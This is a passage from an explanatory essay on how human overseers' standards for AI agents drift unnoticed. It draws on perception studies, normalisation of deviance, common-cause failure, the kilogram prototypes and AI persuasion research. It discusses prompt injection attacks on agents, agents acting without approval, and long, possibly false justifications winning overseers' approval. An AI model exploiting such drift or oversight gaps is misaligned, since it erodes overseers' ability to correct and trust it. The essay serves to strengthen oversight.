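In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, people who had first judged with feedback kept their narrower standard after the feedback stopped. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they received no feedback during the main task. This result otherwise fits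 poorly with this account, but the lasting effect of feedback may help to explain it, because the students had received feedback in practice rounds. They also knew how rare the cancerous cells would be.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. For every participant, a fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. These were mixed with images whose answers were already known, and participants got feedback on those. Cancerous cells appeared in a fifth of the feedback images for some of the 290 participants and in half for the others. The group that saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer of them among the images that needed labels, and raised more false alarms. Two of the researchers list a labelling company, Centaur Labs, as an affiliation, but the finding is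 of a familiar kind and does not obviously favour the company.

Overseers often get one-sided feedback. Someone who blocks a legitimate purchase will probably hear a complaint that day from the colleague waiting for it, but if they approve a bad purchase, nobody may notice for months. The overseer would then hear mostly about false alarms and could become steadily more willing to approve. Neither research team tested feedback this one-sided, but such a shift would follow from Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

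Software does not necessarily drift the way people do. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of examples in which one category became rare. The network leaned towards the common category, as models trained to minimise errors tend to do, and found only 61% of the rare cases. A company that used such a model as a second judge could therefore see it diverge from the human reviewers without knowing which of them had moved.

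### When recent years become the standard

Levari's students made between 240 and 1,000 judgements each, in a single sitting. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and colleagues (2019) studied how people's sense of normal changes over years. They used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to find out which temperatures prompted people to talk about the weather. People posted about it more when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year. If the same unusual temperature returned year after year, they posted about it less.

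Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against roughly the last two to eight years rather than the longer record. A winter that their grandparents would have found extraordinary can therefore become unremarkable in less than a decade. This is faster than the generational amnesia that ecologists describe, because it doesn't require one generation to replace another. It also differs from personal amnesia, because people may remember the old winters well and still compare the current one with the last few.

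The researchers also measured how positive or negative the posts were, and found that people who had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures were still unhappy in them. "Extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it," Moore said in Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*. She called this a boiling-frog effect. An overseer of AI might likewise stop reporting that an agent sends emails without asking because it happens every week, while disliking it as much as ever. The company would see fewer complaints and could easily conclude that its staff had come to accept the behaviour.

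Tweets are an indirect measure, however, because people may stop mentioning the heat when it bores them, even if they don't think it normal. People also don't get used to everything. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* draws on a survey of about 1,600 people who compared 2022 with earlier years. Days that broke heat records affected how severe people thought the daytime heat had been, but had little or no effect on their views of floods, hurricanes or wildfires. An unprecedented event can apparently still stand out. Change is most likely to pass unnoticed when no single year is very different from the one before.

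An agent's growing independence could follow that pattern. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend £100 without approval and raises the limit by a quarter each year. The tenth increase takes it above £900. But an overseer who compares each new limit with the average of the previous five years will never see a limit more than about 1.9 times that average.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

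Organisations also have standards, in the form of written limits, precedents and shared assumptions about which warnings matter. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how these can move. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, a phrase Barkett and colleagues borrowed for their paper on AI laboratories.

The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets allowed for no hot-gas damage to the O-ring seals. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they concluded that the shuttle could fly safely with that much, and this judgement became part of the official case for flying. When a later flight came back with more, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules, and each decision looked reasonable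 compared with the one before.

A good record can justify relaxing a rule, but it is often weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred orders, on average, still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 orders without one. If a company sees 300 clean orders and starts checking only some orders, it will detect fewer mistakes. The agent's record will then look even better, which may lead the company to check even less.

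Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He defines the phrase as "the gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs" (quoted in wonro's *Feeding on Garbage*), and he regards large language models as unreliable components that system designers should not trust. He is particularly concerned with security. Prompt injection lets an attacker hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Companies know this and deploy agents anyway, and Rehberger warns that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of safety.

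The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who recommended the essay on his blog, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it had caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

The comparison with *Challenger* probably understates the problem in one respect. Hot gas tested the shuttle's seals on every launch, so the engineers learned at least a little about them from each safe return. An agent's resistance to hidden instructions is tested only when somebody writes one. A year without an attack may mean that the agent is robust, or merely that nobody has tried. Rehberger argues by analogy and does not measure how far companies have relaxed their controls, so the essay is better evidence of how the process could work than of how common it is.

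People who rate an agent's actions rely heavily on their organisation's precedents. A reviewer may feel uneasy when the agent opens an attachment from an unknown sender, but approve it after seeing that colleagues have approved the same action 200 times without trouble. The reviewer's sense of risk may not have changed, but the organisation now treats approval as the default and asks anyone who objects to explain why.

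### Which mechanisms move one person, and which move everyone

Prevalence-induced concept change occurs within each person, in response to the cases that person sees. Two overseers whose queues contain different proportions of bad behaviour should drift apart, and comparing their judgements would then show that at least one had moved. Overseers who work through the same queue should tend to drift together, and combining their votes will not necessarily correct the error. In the blood-cell experiment, when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the majority verdict of seven people missed more of them than one person chosen at random. Voting can have this effect when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If three people each have a 40% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right only about 35% of the time.

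The normalisation of deviance happens within an organisation, because it depends on shared precedents and on colleagues who confirm one another's views. Outsiders can often see it at once. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu describes mentioning something that everyone at work considered normal, such as a company losing perhaps half of its new hires within a year, and watching the listener's smile turn to horror. Luu's evidence is anecdotal, but it shows why an outside panel can be a good check on a single company. The check weakens if other companies adopt the same practices, because a panel member whose own employer also lets agents run without approval may not be alarmed.

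The reference period shifts in individuals, but it can also shift across a whole society, because everyone in a region has much the same weather. People who have all lived through the same hot summers don't need to persuade one another that such summers are normal. AI agents could have a similar effect if they become common in most workplaces within the same few years. An overseer and a panel member who have never met would then judge an agent's behaviour against much the same recent past.

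Changes in prevalence could also shift standards on this scale. If most people use a handful of AI assistants, and the developers remove the same kinds of bad answer at about the same time, those answers will become rare for almost everyone at once. Overseers and the panel might then grow stricter together. Levari, Moore and Vaughan did not study people judging AI, so applying their findings to overseers is an inference. But the mechanisms they describe require only a change in what people encounter, which can happen without an AI system persuading anyone.

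## Why comparisons cancel out a drift that everyone shares

In the purchasing example, the overseers' average score and the panel's both rose by 25 points over five years, so the gap between them never changed. The company finds the gap by subtracting one average from the other, which removes any change the two groups share. Common-mode drift is drift that moves all the compared parties by the same amount, so the differences between them do not show it. A comparison may miss all or only part of the overseers' drift, and a small model helps to work out how much.

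Suppose a group judges a case that never changes, such as a one-paragraph description of an agent switching to a cheaper supplier without asking. The group's average score, S, is the sum of five parts:

- B is the group's starting value, the score it gave in the first year.
- E × A is the part that AI causes. A is the number of points by which the score would move in people fully exposed to AI influence, and E is the group's actual exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for full.
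- C is a shift from other causes that reach everybody. A famous fraud, for instance, might make a whole country warier of spending that nobody has approved.
- G is a shift peculiar to the group, such as the effect of a new manager who wants quicker approvals.
- Noise is chance variation, which depends on who turned up that day and what mood they were in.

With a small o for the overseers and a small p for the panel, the two scores are:

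Sₒ = Bₒ + Eₒ × A + C + Gₒ + noise

Sₚ = Bₚ + Eₚ × A + C + Gₚ + noise

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap:

Sₒ − Sₚ = (Bₒ − Bₚ) + (Eₒ − Eₚ) × A + (Gₒ − Gₚ) + noise

C was in both lines, so it has gone. The company can also remove the difference in starting values, because it measured that in the first year. Apart from noise, what remains is the change in the gap since then:

Change in the gap = (Eₒ − Eₚ) × A + (Gₒ − Gₚ)

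After the subtraction, the AI-caused shift remains only in proportion to the difference in exposure between the overseers and the panel. The comparison would show all of the shift if the panel had no exposure, and none of it if the panel were as exposed as the overseers, however large A was.

### Panels with different exposure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full exposure raises the score by 10 points and the overseers' exposure is 0.9, so AI has moved their standard by 9 points. If nothing else has changed, the company's result depends on which panel it recruited.

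| Panel's exposure | Panel's own drift | Change in the gap | Overseers' actual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 point | 8 points | 9 points |
| 0.7 | 7 points | 2 points | 9 points |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 0 points | 9 points |

Members of a panel at 0.1 have hardly encountered AI anywhere. Members of a panel at 0.7 may never have used the company's agent, but they use assistants at home and work with people who do. A company with a panel at 0.7 would report that its overseers had drifted by two points on a 100-point scale, and might reasonably decide that this did not matter.

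The gap can also shrink without any improvement in the overseers. Suppose their exposure stays at 0.9 while AI spreads through the rest of society, and the panel's exposure rises over some years from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.7. The gap falls from 8 points to 5 and then to 2. A manager who had introduced refresher training during those years would probably credit the training.

Recruiting more people doesn't help with this. Suppose individual panel members' scores vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 25 members then has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the average of 900 has a margin of about 1. If the panel's exposure is 0.7, the estimated change in the gap is 2 points, give or take 6, with the small panel and 2 points, give or take 1, with the large one. The overseers have still drifted by 9 points. The larger panel reduces the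 noise but not the bias, so the company becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

If the company knew both exposures, it could undo the bias. Leaving aside shifts peculiar to one group, the change in the gap is A times the difference in exposure, so the company can divide by that difference to find A. With the panel at 0.7, this gives 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points at full exposure and 0.9 × 10 = 9 points for the overseers, which is correct. But dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any error in the change by 5. If chance had made the change 3 points instead of 2, the company would estimate a shift of 15 points at full exposure and a drift of 13.5 among the overseers. With the panel at 0.1, the company divides by 0.8, and the same one-point error changes its estimate of the overseers' drift only from 9 to about 10. With the panel at 0.9, the difference in exposure is zero, so the company can't use this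 method.

A bigger panel is worth having once the company makes this correction, because a margin of error of 6 points in the gap becomes 30 in the estimate of A, while a margin of 1 becomes 5. But a bigger panel won't remove an error that comes from G. If the new manager's preference for quick approvals has raised the overseers' scores by one point, the company will count that point as AI influence and multiply it by 5 too.

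Epidemiologists met the same problem decades ago. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, standard comparisons within that population will not detect the cause. They will show only which people are more susceptible. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, these comparisons would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

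Comparisons between people become less informative well before everyone is exposed. *Epidemiology in a changing world* compares two periods. In the one with fewer smokers, smoking accounted for 82% of lung cancer cases and explained 8.4% of the variation in the disease. In the one with more smokers, it accounted for 89% of cases but explained only 2.0% of the variation. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports that in the first Whitehall study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of individual variation in lung cancer deaths, although 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

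A company that compares its overseers with one another could make the mistake Rose described. It might find that standards moved furthest among the least experienced staff, or those most inclined to agree with people, and hire differently. That could well reduce the differences between staff, but the company would learn little about why the whole team's standards moved.

Marmot's remedy for the smoking case is to compare the population with another where few people smoke. A panel with little exposure to AI provides the same kind of comparison for overseers. Marmot adds that researchers distrust such comparisons because two populations can differ in many ways, and the people who fall ill may not be the smokers. The last bracket in the model, the difference in group shifts, represents this problem. The people with the least exposure to AI in 2026 are unlikely to resemble a company's overseers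 in age, work or outlook, so the panel that reveals most of the drift may also have the most other differences from the overseers.

### Rotation and stored scores

Rotation lets a company compare overseers with their replacements. Suppose a company moves its overseers to other work every six months, and they drift by 1 point for each month they spend supervising the agent. Suppose also that everyone in society, overseers included, drifts by a further 0.25 points a month.

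When the first overseers leave, the job has moved them 6 points above the original standard and society has moved them another 1.5, for a total of 7.5. Society has moved their replacements by the same 1.5 points, so the company finds a difference of 6 between the two groups. Five years in, the departing overseers stand 21 points above the original standard and their replacements 15, so the difference is still 6. Every handover gives the same result, and an auditor who read all ten comparisons in order would see a stable, well-understood habituation effect.

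Rotation still helps by keeping job drift to 6 points or less, whereas an overseer who stayed in the post might have kept drifting for years. But society's drift passes 6 points after two years and reaches 15 after five. Rotating overseers every three months would halve the maximum job drift to 3 points without reducing society's drift.

The calculation also assumes that recruits have not done this work before. A recruit who has just spent six months supervising a similar agent elsewhere already has 6 points of job drift when they arrive. The company would find no difference between the recruit and the person leaving, and could conclude that its overseers do not drift.

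If the company kept the recruits' first scores, it has the information it needs. On their first day, successive groups of recruits score 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 points above the original standard, and so on up to 15. That series shows society's drift. The drift disappears only when the company subtracts each group's scores from those of the people they replace and records the difference.

Keeping scores in this way turns rotation into a snapshot, and snapshots behave differently from panels in the model. The company compares a group with itself at an earlier date, so the only part that cancels is the starting value:

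Rise in the overseers' score = Eₒ × A + C + Gₒ + noise

The raw difference between old and new scores includes shared drift. If the overseers' exposure is 0.9, full exposure adds 10 points, and other causes have moved everyone by 3, that difference is 12 points for the overseers. The panel, with an exposure of 0.7, would score 10 points above its own stored scores but only 2 points below the overseers, because the comparison cancels the 10 points of drift they share.

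If a company has stored scores from both groups, rather than just one, and knows the exposures, it can use the 2-point gap to calculate that A is 10. It can then attribute 9 of the overseers' 12 points to AI and the other 3 to causes that reached everyone. This doesn't work in the purchasing example, because both groups rose by exactly 25 points. The four averages fit two explanations equally well: AI may have influenced both groups equally, or it may have influenced neither and both may have moved because of something else, such as news of how well other companies' agents were doing.

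The arithmetic of a snapshot is sound, and the weakness is in how people explain the result. The people explaining it are the overseers whose scores rose, or managers and auditors who lived through the same five years, and they can give reasons for the rise that would seem just as convincing if the rise were a mistake.

### Safety systems that fail together

Engineers have long had to deal with shared causes of failure in systems that use several copies of a part for safety. Backup pumps, for example, come from the same factory and the same crew maintains them, so their failures aren't independent. If they were, and each pump failed once in every hundred demands, three pumps would all fail together only once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

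*Common Cause Failures*, a set of slides by the engineer Rausand, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which is why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which is why the same thing affected several parts. Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures, environment or location. For overseers and a panel, the root cause would be whatever in their contact with AI shifts a person's standard. A coupling factor would be whatever exposes both groups to it, such as using the same two or three popular assistants.

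The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which a risk-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets out as follows. Take a part's total probability of failure, Q, and split it into an independent portion and a shared portion:

Q = (1 − β) × Q + β × Q

Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared failure disables every part in the group. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of bad decision with probability 0.01, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. The probability of a shared miss is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each reviewer misses independently with probability 0.009, so the chance that all three do is 0.009³, or less than one in a million. In total, all three miss the decision about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as if all their misses were independent (0.01³, or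 one in a million).

Redundancy cannot bring the total probability of failure below the probability of a common-cause failure, according to Jones (2025) in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. Jones reports that shared causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and that adding identical units beyond the second or third usually helps little. If one reviewer has a 1 in 100 chance of a miss, and a tenth of misses have a shared cause, adding a second reviewer cuts the chance that everyone misses to about 1 in 925. A third cuts it to 1 in 999, and seven more get it no lower than 1 in 1,000.

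The NRC handbook also notes that operators of nuclear plants have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with finer ones, in which a shared cause can disable only some of the parts. If half of the shared failures in the example affected only two of the three reviewers, all three would miss the bad decision about 1 time in 2,000. That is better, but still about 500 times the rate of one in a million.

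Jones recommends diversity as a defence. Engineers can use parts with different technologies and from different makers, and avoid giving them the same control, power supply or location. A company could likewise choose reference panel members who work in different fields and use different assistants or none. Diversity has limits, though. In an example from the NRC handbook, the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had some pumps driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, so that one kind would still run if the other failed. In 1998 the packing failed in both kinds. Two panels from different professions can also share a component if their members all ask the same chatbot for advice.

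Parts with a shared weakness can fail at different times. Rausand gives the example of several gas detectors in one humid room, where the damp makes each detector more likely to fail, but the failures may come a long time apart. Drift in human judges is more like this than like a power cut, which would disable every detector at once. A comparison made after one group has drifted but before the other has will therefore show a gap. If the gap later closes, the second group may have drifted too, which is another reason to be careful about a gap that closes.

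*Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, an earlier paper by the same NASA engineer, Jones, distinguishes common-event failures from common-mode failures. In a common-event failure, one outside event, such as a lightning strike, disables several running systems at once but leaves stored spares intact. In a common-mode failure, two systems fail in the same way for the same reason, perhaps at different times, and the spares have the same weakness. As a company's spare overseers, recruits protect it against something that happened only to the present team, such as a run of persuasive explanations from the agent, but not against a change in the culture that produced both the team and the recruits.

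The parallel has three weak points. First, the figure of a tenth comes from hardware, and the shared fraction for human judges could be far higher or lower. Second, the beta-factor model describes whether parts fail, while the drift model describes how far a score moves, so the 1 in 1,000 doesn't measure the size of a drift. Third, an engineer can test a suspect gas detector by releasing some gas next to it, but testing a reviewer's standard that way would require a case whose right answer doesn't depend on anybody's standard.

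### The kilogram and its copies

Metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, had the same difficulty with something much simpler than a judgement. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept the cylinder and six official copies in a locked vault near Paris, and member countries had their own copies.

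In 1927 the physicist Guillaume predicted in a history of the bureau that the definition of the kilogram would be stable to one part in a hundred million, or 10 micrograms, for 10,000 years. Over the prototype's first hundred years, most of its official copies gained mass relative to it, by about 50 micrograms on average. *Kilogram*, a page from NIST, the US measurement institute, explains that the prototype always weighed exactly one kilogram, even if it gained or lost mass, because it was the definition. Nobody could therefore tell whether the copies had grown heavier or the prototype lighter, though NIST thinks a combination of the two is more likely.

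At the last full check, which ended in 1992, 22 of 27 other prototypes also appeared to have gained mass since their first calibration, so perhaps the international prototype had changed rather than its copies. But the copies shared many features, including their alloy and the way people cleaned them, and any of these could have changed their masses together. Davis (2003) reported in *The SI unit of mass* that nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism for either explanation, so that "one is left in doubt". He also could not exclude the possibility that the prototype and all its copies were drifting together against the constants of physics. No measurement had yet shown such a drift, and weighing the cylinders against one another could not have detected it.

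The prototype's makers chose it in the 1880s because its mass matched that of an older platinum cylinder, the Kilogramme des Archives. Measurements in 1939 indicated that the older cylinder had lost about 430 micrograms in 58 years. Davis remarks that this raises the question of how much it had already lost before anyone matched the prototype to it.

In 2014, the bureau's staff found some shared drift when they washed the prototype and its six copies for the first time in 22 years. Each cylinder lost 13 to 17 micrograms of accumulated contamination. The losses were so similar that weighing the seven against one another beforehand would have shown differences of only a few micrograms. The staff could see the loss because they weighed each cylinder, before and after washing, against two other cylinders left unwashed.

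The same exercise showed that the bureau's working standards, the everyday weights it used to calibrate other countries' kilograms, had been losing mass since 1992. By 2014 the bureau's working unit was 35 micrograms out, and the error had spread to everyone who relied on it. PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from Germany's measurement institute, gives corrections that grow steadily from about 4 micrograms for calibrations in 2003 to 35 for those in 2013. According to the notice, PTB had passed the changes on in its own calibrations. Yet when CIPM (2015), the international committee that supervises the bureau, advised national institutes on the corrections, it noted the good uniformity of their mass measurements around the world. The institutes would be expected to agree, because they had all taken their kilogram from the same set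 of weights.

Since 2015 the bureau has kept its standards at three levels of use, according to slides from BIPM. It uses some weights for current work, checks them once a year against a second set that otherwise stays in storage, and takes out a third set only every five years. The method assumes that unused weights stay stable, which is reasonable when wear from handling is the main cause of change. A company could similarly keep a panel that it consults only every few years. That would guard against members growing used to the company's cases, but they would still live in the same society as everyone else and could drift with it, much as the prototype and its copies gathered the same dirt in the vault.

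Metrologists solved the problem on 20 May 2019 by defining the kilogram in terms of the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, instead of the cylinder. Laboratories can now determine a mass with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, or by adding up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. The two methods use such different equipment that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other, which is the kind of diversity Jones recommends.

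Even with the constant, the kilogram still depends on human judgement. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2026) explains that laboratories' independent results do not yet agree well enough for each to rely on its own, so all of them use an agreed value. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), from the committee that oversees this work, describes how experts calculated it. The average of the last three international comparisons put the old prototype at 15 micrograms below one kilogram. Using that average would have changed the previous agreed value by 8 micrograms, but the experts limited the change to 5 to keep the scale steady. They therefore put the prototype at 12 micrograms below one kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

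A committee therefore still decides what laboratories call a kilogram. Unlike in 1992, the laboratories can keep improving their measurements of a constant of nature, which does not wear, and if they all drift together, a better instrument can show it. An overseer's score of 55 is not tied to any such constant, so a company can at most hope for a reference that drifts more slowly than its overseers do, or for different reasons.

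Like the divergence of the copies, a large gap in the drift model does not show which group moved. If the gap between overseers and panel has grown by 8 points, the overseers may have risen by 9 and the panel by 1, as in the first row of the table. The gap would also grow by 8 points if the overseers had not moved and the panel had become stricter after a year of alarming news about AI. Stored scores from both groups would show which average moved.

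### When the model's assumptions fail

The correction that recovers the overseers' drift from a small gap depends on the effect of AI being proportional to exposure, on AI moving everyone in the same direction, and on the company being able to measure exposure. All three assumptions are doubtful for human judgement.

The shift is not linear in exposure if a little exposure causes most of it. Suppose the shift rises steadily to 10 points at an exposure of 0.5 and then stops. Overseers at 0.9 and a panel at 0.7 have both moved by 10 points, so the gap between them has not changed. The company divides this zero change by the 0.2 difference in exposure and wrongly concludes that AI has had no effect on anyone. If instead only exposure above 0.8 has an effect, the panel at 0.7 has not moved. It is then as good a reference as a panel with no exposure to AI, and correcting for its exposure makes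 the company overestimate the drift.

A company can test for this by using two panels with different exposure. If the effect is proportional, panels at 0.1 and 0.5 should show gaps of 8 and 4 points from the overseers. If the effect stops growing at 0.5, the gaps will be 8 and 0. The panel at 0.1 shows the same gap in both cases, so a single panel, even a very good one, cannot distinguish the two kinds of effect.

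The assumption that everyone drifts in the same direction fails if AI makes some people more permissive and others less. Suppose half the overseers move up by 10 points and half move down by 10. Their average and its gap from the panel stay the same, but two overseers who used to agree may now be 20 points apart. The company can easily find this drift by checking the spread of scores as well as the average. If the panel reacts against AI, the gap exaggerates the drift. For example, if the overseers rise by 9 points and the panel falls by 7, the gap grows by 16, nearly twice the overseers' real drift. This error is probably less dangerous than missing a drift, since a company that sees the gap grow by 16 points will investigate.

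Exposure is the hardest of the three to measure, because no instrument records the influence that reaches people second-hand. Small errors in it can greatly change the calculated drift. In the earlier example of a 2-point gap, suppose the overseers' exposure is 0.9 and the panel's is really 0.7, so the true drift is 9 points. If the company believes the panel's exposure is 0.8, it calculates a drift of 18 points. If it believes 0.5, it calculates 4.5. If it assumes 0.1 because the members have never used its agent, it calculates a little over 2 points, almost what it would have reported without any correction.

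## Evidence that AI use changes human judgement, and how widely

AI causes common-mode drift only if it changes how people judge, and also shifts the judgement of the people a company uses for comparison in the same direction. Experiments show clearly that AI can change people's judgement, at least for a while. The evidence that such changes spread through society is thinner and comes mostly from studies of vocabulary. The idea that these changes reinforce themselves rests largely on modelling.

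### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder and half happier, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

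The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards sadness, it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every array as sad, because the tilt was the only pattern in the labels that could improve its guesses.

Fifty new people then judged 300 arrays alongside the biased network. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of arrays sad. In their last block with it, they called 61.4% sad, counting only the answers they gave before seeing the network's. Another group did the same task with other people's answers instead and did not become more biased.

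Part of the difference came from what participants thought they were dealing with. They finished at about 55% whether the researchers passed the network off as a person or people's answers off as an AI's. They also deferred more to the network, changing their answer in 33% of the cases where its answer differed from theirs, compared with 11% where another person's did.

Glickman and Sharot's participants recorded their judgements before they saw the AI's recommendation, and their threshold still moved. A company that has its overseers work in this order would stop them copying a particular answer, but might not stop their threshold from moving.

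Working with an AI can also improve people's judgement, as well as bias it. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was moving right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. One overstated the percentage by 25 points on average. After 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. When another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, their estimates shifted by 5 points, and the shift grew as they went on. With an accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

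The participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were equally large. Overseers may therefore underestimate how much a bad adviser has influenced them, and asking them is a poor way to measure the AI's influence.

AI can change people's judgement even when they don't work with it. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, for portraits of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then asked 100 people which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's, before and after showing them either the AI's portraits or abstract patterns. People who saw the portraits chose the white man more often afterwards, and those who saw the patterns did not.

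Glickman and Sharot could measure the bias so precisely because their questions about faces and dots had right answers. Research on opinions comes closer to judgements about what an agent should be free to do, which have no right answer.

### Assistants with opinions

In 2023 Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and his colleagues published an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a language model that favoured one side. Both their texts and their survey answers moved towards that side. Scientific American quoted Naaman as saying that autocomplete is now everywhere and that deliberate bias in AI tools has become very plausible.

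Sterling Williams-Ceci, also at Cornell, led a larger follow-up with Naaman. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an assistant offered biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions changed attitudes more than reading the same kind of text did.

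About 30% of the participants accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. A company that estimated its overseers' exposure by counting accepted suggestions would record these people as unexposed.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. An overseer with such an assistant might write a sincere rule about agents' spending without thinking of an objection the assistant left out. The paper describes its evidence as not strictly causal and warns that the effect may depend on the assistant having an opinion. Researchers chose that opinion in all these experiments, so the results show what a slanted tool can do, but not how slanted ordinary tools are.

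### Persuasion that mostly fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion, which also had the longest follow-up. The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

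The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and competitive debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Even after the researchers coached them by showing them what the AI would have written in their place, their effect was about 4 points smaller than the AI's.

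Much of the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters came from writing more. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and the debaters 54. When researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell them apart. If these results hold for an agent explaining its own purchases, a long justification would win more approvals than a short one, whether or not it was true.

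In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people had given more of a £1 bonus to charity when persuaded by AI than when persuaded by professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

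A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small compared with the 25-point rise in the purchasing example, but it came from a single conversation, and overseers talk to AI systems every working day. If ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, the total would be 19 points. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the last, the total would stay at about 2. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world consequences may depend on how often people converse with AI, but they did not test repeated conversations on the same subject over months. Their AI systems also argued for an assigned position, whereas an ordinary assistant is not instructed to persuade everyone of the same view.

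People can also resist AI's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. It persuaded people less if they had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. So a population that came to distrust AI would probably drift more slowly. But labelling text as AI-generated may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

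Research on flattery comes closest to showing that AI use changes moral standards. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots that take their users' side can make people less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict and to repair it, according to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. People also trusted these chatbots more and preferred them. A change in what people think they owe one another matters more than a misjudged cloud of dots. But the finding concerns how people judge their own conduct, and an overseer who has become more lenient with themselves has not necessarily become more lenient with a purchasing agent.

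### From chatbots into ordinary speech

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Other companies' assistants add to the total, though many people use more than one. A company would have trouble assembling a reference panel with no AI users.

Researchers have looked for signs of this wider influence in vocabulary, because chatbots use some words unusually often. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, tended to use "delve" where a person would more likely write "explore" or "examine". *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found such words becoming more common in both. But speakers often write out their talks beforehand, possibly with a chatbot's help.

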